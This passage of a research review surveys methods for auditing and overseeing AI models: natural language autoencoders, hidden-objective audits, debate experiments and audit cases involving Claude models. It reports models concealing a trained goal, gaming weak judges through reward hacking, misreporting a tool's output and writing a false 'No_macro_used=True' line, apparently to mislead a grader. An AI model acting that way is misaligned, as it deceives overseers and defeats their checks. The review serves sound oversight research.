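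Li and colleagues also claim that models have privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. The scores in the table fit this claim. But on the hint questions, a copy of Qwen3-8B has an advantage that does not require it to examine its own reasoning. To predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint, the copy can answer the question itself, and it will probably choose the same option.

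On the feature questions, other models had to read states in a format they were not built for. A much larger Llama model scored 64 when it started with a random conversion between the formats, and 74 when the researchers first trained the conversion to match the two models' states, so most of its disadvantage came from the unfamiliar format.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of privileged access in a different test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether changes to a prompt would change Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and did the same with Llama as the target. In each case, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. The predictors could see what the target had written, which may explain why being a copy of it gave no advantage. If this result holds more widely, a model's explanation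 of its own behaviour deserves no more trust than one from another model trained equally well.

Models that make good predictions do not necessarily write good explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations. The explanations helped weak AI judges predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

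### A hidden goal and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the goal of getting high scores from a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training. They invented a research paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. For instance, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

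Marks and colleagues first trained a Claude model on documents about the invented paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. They used the other five to test whether the model had learned anything more general than 47 habits, and it acted on these too. This supports the claim that it had a broader goal, although it had read about all 52 preferences in the documents.

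Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three could examine the model's internal states and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. *AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of models with planted behaviours, notes that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. The fourth team did not find it.

With only four teams, the experiment is weak evidence about how much access matters. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the fourth team. The successful teams had access to both the internal states and the training data, so the result does not show which they needed. The training data included the documents about the invented paper, and those documents practically gave away the answer. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody planned is unlikely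 to find a document that describes it.

### The same goal without the training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents in place of the human teams. The agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could all question the model, and different groups also had some combination of an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and access to the training data. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned about its reward-model preferences as a documented phenomenon. Listing odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, was not enough.

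Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the NLA to the model's reply. Some of the resulting descriptions labelled the behaviour with phrases like "known reward model biases". The researchers had trained the NLA on general text that contained nothing about the invented paper, so it must have recovered the idea from the model's activations or from its own starting weights, which came from the model under study.

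Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They produced components for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded when the sparse autoencoder's training data included the documents about the paper and failed when it did not, so the earlier success may have been just a complicated way of searching those documents.

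The choice of layer in the rerun may make NLAs look more useful than they would be in an ordinary audit. The researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model, where they usually work, mentioned specific preferences but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

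The researchers also changed the grading rules. They thought the earlier rules gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it. This is reasonable, since such evidence can be as good as a training document, but the clause favours the tool they were testing. They matched the verdicts of the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, to their own on 22 reports, then finalised the rules before grading all the runs.

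The NLA gave no benefit to agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the documents. These agents often found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". They did better than agents that could search all the data, because those agents looked mainly in the later training data. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect behaviours they had already found to the idea behind them. If a model's goal arose without anyone planning it, the model may never have read a description of that goal, so there may be no such idea for an NLA to find.

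### More training, mixed results

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests on Qwen3-8B that resemble an auditor's work more closely. Each test concerns something the model might not report accurately.

The first test concerns latent knowledge, meaning information that a model's activations contain but the model cannot or will not state. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old prose and essays for which they knew each blogger's age group, each book's period and each essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify these, either from the text or from NLA descriptions of its activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question.

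This suggests that the activations contained information the model did not use when asked directly. But the verbalizer may have made some of the inferences itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from the descriptions, so we would learn little from the same test about how much NLAs could add for a model that capable.

In the second test, a judge used an NLA description to try to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. They also asked the last question without the square, and repeated both versions five times. They counted the square as the cause if the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. Earlier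 tests were about whether the square marked correct answers, which anyone could find out by reading the questions, whereas the answer here depends on what the model would have done without the square.

In the third test, Qwen3-8B had to look up facts, citations or statuses with a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases in which it reliably made up a result without admitting it, then looked for NLA descriptions of the result as fake. The same method flagged only about 1 per cent of transcripts without fabrication. A description such as "mock license records" could mean that the model registered the fabrication, or only that its state reflected the missing tool result. The description would help an auditor find fabricated results in either case, but only the first would support a claim that the model knowingly deceived. The scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing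 did not use them to compare NLAs.

They then followed the other scores over 500 rounds of joint training. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some kept rising while others stopped or fell:

| What the NLA has to reveal | How the researchers know it | Score after the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | They trained the model to keep it | mostly rises |
| An idea added to the activations | They added it | mostly rises |
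| A misleading hint's influence | They removed the hint | stays flat |
| The age group of a blog's author | The author's age is on record | stays flat |
| The period of a book | The book's date is on record | falls |
| A method for solving a maths problem | A judge finds the method plausible | falls |

The NLAs kept getting better at rebuilding activations during training, even while the last two scores fell. A description has limited space, so details that help rebuild an activation may have displaced details that would help an auditor. The flat scores may have another cause, since the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without a hint.

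The two scores that kept rising were on tests for things researchers had put into the model's weights or activations. These are only a few tests on one model, and other differences between them could explain the pattern. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, developers who used secret-word tests to decide how long to train an NLA could make it worse at finding other things.

Bazzani and Mossing also built another NLA that reads several layers, takes in information from earlier positions and finishes training with a short round that rewards true claims. It did better than the original on most tests, but not on hint influence or the age of a blog's author. Penalising false claims throughout training made them rarer, mostly because the descriptions became vague.

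### Whether planted answers resemble unplanned ones

Recovering planted answers is useful to an auditor only if the method also works on states that nobody planted. One reason to doubt that it will is that an interpreter's ability to find a planted behaviour depends heavily on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

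The researchers then tested activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' success varied widely between models with the same quirk, and the ranking of the seven training methods changed from one quirk to another. One method altered part of the data in a normal stage of training instead of adding a separate round on the quirk, which is closer to how a quirk might arise unplanned. The oracles' success was usually among the lowest on models trained this way.

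Quirks were even harder to find when a model had learned them from the outputs of another affected model. The oracles identified these quirks 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent in directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial training data leave traces of their own, which the new model does not pick up. A high score on a planted quirk may therefore depend more on how researchers planted it than on the interpreter's skill. The models were small and the quirks harmless, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.

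Karvonen and colleagues tested interpreters on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated method runs a model on real user conversations, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that generates a random number. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but with the values 10 and 2 it returned numbers from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

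Experimenters can know the right answer without planting it, by editing a conversation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues showed an AI predictor the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, but none of these tools improved the predictions. For Gemma-3-27B, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

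Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the same kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviour. A secret word or a hidden goal often shows up in a model's activations even when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor can look for ideas that seem out of place. But the names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know that they caused the mistake, which the tools rarely show. Among claims that were true, NLA descriptions stated the causal connection only 0.6 per cent of the time.

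An experiment with secret words supports part of this explanation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version trained to keep a word secret, then had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the training had left a trace that did not depend on the conversation.

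Another experiment used models trained on bad advice in a narrow area, such as medicine or finance. Such models can then behave badly on unrelated subjects. This broader misbehaviour is closer to an unplanned state, because the training data did not directly teach it. The NLA detected it better than a method without access to activations, but worse than the best methods. The comparison also required the original model, which auditors may not have.

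Other evidence suggests that interpreters can find unplanned states. Nobody trained Qwen3-8B to conceal a writer's native language, yet NLA descriptions helped to reveal it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and NLA descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, which they later found.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the NLA contributed in cases like this. They described four behaviours from the NLA study to older Claude models without giving the causes. The right cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. But guessing a cause is easier than confirming it, and an auditor still has to decide which guesses to investigate.

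Training on planted causes may not carry over well either. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method for making chains of thought more faithful improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary exam questions. Transfer in the other direction worked better when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits to ordinary conversations. The models also became much better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answers. Varied, unplanned behaviour may therefore be better training material than hints, although this experiment covered only two models.

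The negative result for interpretability tools has limits. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The baseline was also strong, because Claude Opus 4.8 could often work out the effect of an edit just by reading the conversation. The test covers only behaviour whose cause a prompt edit can reveal. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but never says so, there may be no edit that removes the suspicion without changing anything else.

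## Experiments with human judges who know less than the source

Most people who use an AI system decide whether to believe it by reading what it writes, without examining its activations. Researchers measure how well this works by giving people questions that an AI system can answer better than they can, then scoring their judgements against answers the people do not have.

### Two advisers and a hidden story

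In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems debate opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. Each system tries to expose flaws in the other's case, so the judge may recognise the right answer despite being unable to work it out. The proposal assumes that a false answer is harder to defend than to refute.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of one language model acted as advisers and could read the story, but the judge could not. Each adviser argued for an assigned answer over three rounds, writing up to 150 words per round. A program marked the advisers' quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

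They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | People's accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two advisers in a debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the story to score at least 89 per cent, so debate nearly made up for not being able to read it. Judges who asked questions during a debate did no better than judges who only read the transcript. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the adviser with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

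The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate when two equally skilled advisers argued opposite sides, because the extra skill helped the adviser with the right answer more. The judges became less accurate when they heard from only one adviser.

These results depend on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, an adviser could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges also lacked only information, and could have answered most of the questions by reading the story. Seeing the whole proof doesn't help someone assess it if it is too hard for them to follow.

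### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the same formats on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. But on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the advisers had no text hidden from the judges, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

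Consultancy is a weak baseline when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When a second adviser argued against that choice, judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

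*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a similar situation. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to a chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

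People scored 55 per cent before talking to the chatbot and 71 per cent afterwards, but would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting its answer. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on questions the chatbot got wrong but did not reliably improve their scores overall. In a second study, people could check a model's answers online, and became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

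An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that people simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This strategy works only while people know things the model does not, so it will become less useful as models improve.

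### Changing people's minds

Two experiments tested whether debate helps people who start with a belief about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The AI advisers could cite reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The advisers in this second study were stronger models than Rahman's but had no hidden text to quote. In both studies, people gave an answer before and after reading the arguments.

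| Study | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. A single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

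The 2026 study found a larger gain, but its debate group started below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. If everyone in the group had tossed a coin for their second answer, their average would have risen by about 9 points. Comparing the final scores avoids this problem. The debate group finished 9 points ahead of the group with one adviser, but with roughly 100 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. The study therefore gives only modest evidence that two advisers are better than one.

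Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a vote among small groups and gave more weight to confident people, debate raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

### Using a weaker AI model as the judge

People cannot read the millions of answers a model produces in training, so developers would like a trusted but weaker model to judge them. Carro and colleagues found that debate often failed to help such judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

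Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for why debate helps some judges and not others. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. If it is right, developers could use problems with known answers to test in advance whether a critic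 is likely to help.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. Where the critic helped, it reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more correct ones.

Very weak judges may do better when their advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers settle their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with this method than with debate, but two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers.

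A judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail once a model is trained on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its solution correct. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 without it, compared with 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

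The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but also made it harder for the critic to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to measure the model's accuracy. On tasks without such answers, developers could easily mistake rising rewards for progress.

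### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

A convincing explanation supports an answer only if right answers tend to come with more convincing explanations than wrong ones. The single-adviser sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study show how small this difference can be. In the 83 sessions where the judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, about 75 per cent of judges changed their minds. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, 51 per cent did.

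Judges were only about 1.5 times as likely to give in to a right adviser as to a wrong one. Because most judges had started with the right answer, about 71 of the 133 who changed their minds ended up wrong. Judges would have done better with an adviser that was usually right, but their reason to believe it would then be mostly its record, which they could learn only through direct checks.

Training on human approval could make convincing explanations even weaker evidence. Rewarding a model for answers that people accept might produce the reporter described earlier, which says what a human would believe whether or not it is true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three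 minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. These judges approved the models' output more often after training than before, but it was hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
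| Programs, from passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Suppose people accept 80 per cent of right answers both before and after training. In the first row, they would be about twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one before training, but only 1.2 times as likely afterwards.

The people judging the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But these programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a type of probe that had detected planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing at identifying the trained model's wrong programs, which is another reason to doubt that success on planted behaviour carries over to unplanned behaviour.

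However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected and reran one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The figures in the table show that people can be much worse at judging one model's output than another's, but are poor evidence of what ordinary training does.

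In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts. The experts included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were still more persuasive when the experts chose their issues, did research, practised for hours and could win a £1,000 bonus.

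The AI system's advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the amount of factual content mattered more than tailoring messages to the listener or using a larger model.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, not whether people ended up closer to the truth, and more information can be a good reason to change one's mind. But someone who receives twenty claims and has time to check two may be persuaded by the eighteen they didn't check. Similarly, detailed descriptions of a model's internal state can seem well supported even when most of the details are false, as with many of the natural language autoencoders discussed earlier.

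### Checking answers against one another

People who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers cannot both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for such conflicts in three areas. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get worse and then improve, although a record normally stands until somebody beats it. An AI system for bail decisions granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

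Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that a river will flood next spring. In a separate conversation, it gives a 55 per cent chance that the river will not flood. One of these must happen and both cannot, so the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 115. If the right probability of a flood is p, the two errors together are at least

|0.60 − p| + |0.55 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.15.

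At least one forecast is therefore wrong by 7.5 points or more. The check does not show which one, but it can be used to improve the pair before spring. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 52.5 and 47.5 per cent, which lowers the total squared error from 0.463 to 0.451 if the river floods and from 0.563 to 0.551 if it does not.

The chess check uses symmetry. Suppose a program gives White an 80 per cent chance of winning a position in which neither side can castle. A tester swaps left and right, so that a rook on a1 goes to h1 and a king on g1 goes to b1. Every legal move still has a mirror image, so White's chances should be the same. If the program now gives White 30 per cent, at least one of its evaluations is wrong by 25 points or more. The tester also has to know when the symmetry holds. If either side could still castle, the mirrored position would not be equivalent, because the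 king starts closer to one rook than to the other, and a correct program might evaluate the two positions differently.

A source can pass these checks and still be wrong. The forecaster could give a 90 per cent chance of a flood and a 10 per cent chance of no flood for a river that has been dry for a century. A chess program that only counted pieces would pass every mirror test, even when it favoured a side that was about to be checkmated. Developers could also make a forecaster pass by asking it only for the chance of a flood and subtracting that from 100 per cent to get the chance of no flood, but this would not make the first forecast more accurate.

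Consistency checks can therefore refute answers but not confirm them. Passing many varied checks, like passing the shuffle test for translations, is evidence that the source isn't making up each answer separately. The source could still be making the same mistake throughout.

People can use the same idea in conversation. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the chatbot's own answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the person got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions, or did both. In another 20, the chatbot simply supported the right answer this time.

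### When several models agree

The mistakes of different AI models are far from independent, so asking a second model may not catch a mistake that the first makes consistently. By contrast, the four translations of the Assyrian inscription were convincing partly because the translators had worked separately.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so more than 99.8 per cent of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may not make their agreement more informative.

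A majority vote among models does not always identify the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which model to believe.

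*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the overlap on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, then averaging their forecasts reduces the error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and however many more someone adds, they will never be worth more than 1.3.

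The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because the human figure comes from earlier research and because some shared error is unavoidable. When an event surprises everyone, all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

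Disagreement between models is still useful, because it shows that at least one is wrong. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the models had learned from different material or used different methods, for example if one were a language model and the other a program that simulates the physics of a river.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A person can also test an interpretation by learning from it. If someone has grasped an idea behind a stronger player's moves, they should find good moves they would have missed before. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). AlphaZero is a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

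They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations, treating each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of change in the activations. To find one, they compared the activations along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along worse lines, and searched for a direction that separated the two. Some directions found this way could be useless, so they kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn, judged by whether it chose more of the stronger version's moves after training on example positions. They also required each concept to be new, which they tested by checking that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

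Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. The researchers did not have to put the concepts into words, so the test avoids the risk that a fluent description misleads people. AlphaZero's strength is also clear from the games it wins, which is a good reason to treat its moves as the right answers.

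With only four players, the improvement could be due to chance. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. They may also have learned something simpler than the concept, such as that the natural move is usually wrong in this kind of puzzle. Researchers could test this by having other grandmasters study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that do not share a concept. If that group improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain.

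Even a clear improvement would not show that the players understood the concept as AlphaZero represents it, because several concepts can lead to the same move. A harder test would use similar-looking positions where the concept does not apply. Players who had only learned to imitate AlphaZero's style would probably choose the same kind of move there too, while players who had understood the concept should know not to use it there.

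## Audits, an incident investigation and machine-written mathematics

When developers audit a model before release or investigators examine an incident, they have no planted answer to check their conclusions against. They have to interpret what the system did and then look for evidence that doesn't depend on that interpretation. Anthropic's researchers faced this problem when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a model's activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the researchers try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. They did this much better in some cases than in others.

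### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that led to a Russian reply mentioned vodka, which seemed a likely cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had also mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka". These descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker.

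The researchers then examined five conversations that ended in replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just naming foreign languages at random. But the model switched languages in all five conversations, so they do not show how often the descriptions mention a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English.

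The descriptions named a language before the prompt gave any plausible reason for it, so the researchers suspected a mistake in the training data. They thought someone might have translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found training data that matched this description. Of the three cases described here, this one has the most independent confirmation, because the mismatched pairs are in the training data, where an error by the NLA could not have put them.

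The data explain the model's behaviour better than they explain its internal state. A model trained on such pairs might learn to guess the user's first language, or it might learn to answer translated-sounding English in the original language without representing anything about the user. To test which it learned, researchers could have a user say that she is a native English speaker and ask about a paragraph translated from Russian. Retraining the model without the faulty data would test whether the data caused the switching.

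The NLA may also have contributed less than it appears to have. Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the causes of such behaviours from a short description (see the section on planted answers).

### A tool that returned the wrong number

The auditors also noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising output from a tool. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions said that users could not see the tool's output and told it to report results accurately. The model therefore gave the right answer but misreported what the tool had returned.

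The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, like the one for the question about Dallas. A component for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. The model drew on both when it answered, but more strongly on its own earlier result.

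This confirmation is less independent than the evidence from the training data. The graph does not use the NLA's words, so it would not repeat a phrase that the NLA had made up. But both methods use the same model's activations, and the researchers already had an explanation in mind when they consulted the graph.

The graph also doesn't show why the model didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect answer only at the reported number, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but did not plan to deceive. This relies on the absence of deception from the earlier descriptions, which is weak evidence because in the blackmail test the descriptions missed suspicions that the model had written down.

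A better test would be to change the instructions to say that the user can see the tool's output. If the model left out the conflict because the user could not see that output, it should now mention 492. If it was only repeating its earlier answer, the change should make little difference. The researchers could also set a problem that the model cannot solve without the tool. With no earlier answer to rely on, the model should report whatever number the tool returns.

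### A false line in a script

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of instructions). It used one anyway, and its script contained the line "No_macro_used=True". According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output.

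Anyone can read the script and confirm that the line is false, but only the NLA's descriptions support the claim about why the model wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with the experiment on rewards for even numbers, described in the section on changing the cause. That experiment, which used Opus 4.6 and an artificial task, suggests that a Claude model can act on information about rewards without mentioning it, but not that Mythos Preview was trying to fool a grader. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary that NLAs "revealed" that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

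A more innocent explanation is also possible: the model planned to avoid macros and then failed to. Language models write from top to bottom, and the line was at the top of the script, so the model wrote it before using the macro unless it went back to edit the script. Researchers could look for scripts in which the model wrote the same line and did avoid macros. If the descriptions mention misleading a grader just as often for those scripts, they are no evidence of a trick in this one.

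| Case | Best confirmation | What the confirmation relies on | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | Faulty training data | A record outside the model | Whether the model represented the user's first language |
| 491 instead of 492 | An attribution graph | The same model's activations, read by another method | Whether the model meant to deceive |
| "No_macro_used=True" | An experiment with rewards | A different model and task | Whether the model wrote the line to mislead a grader |

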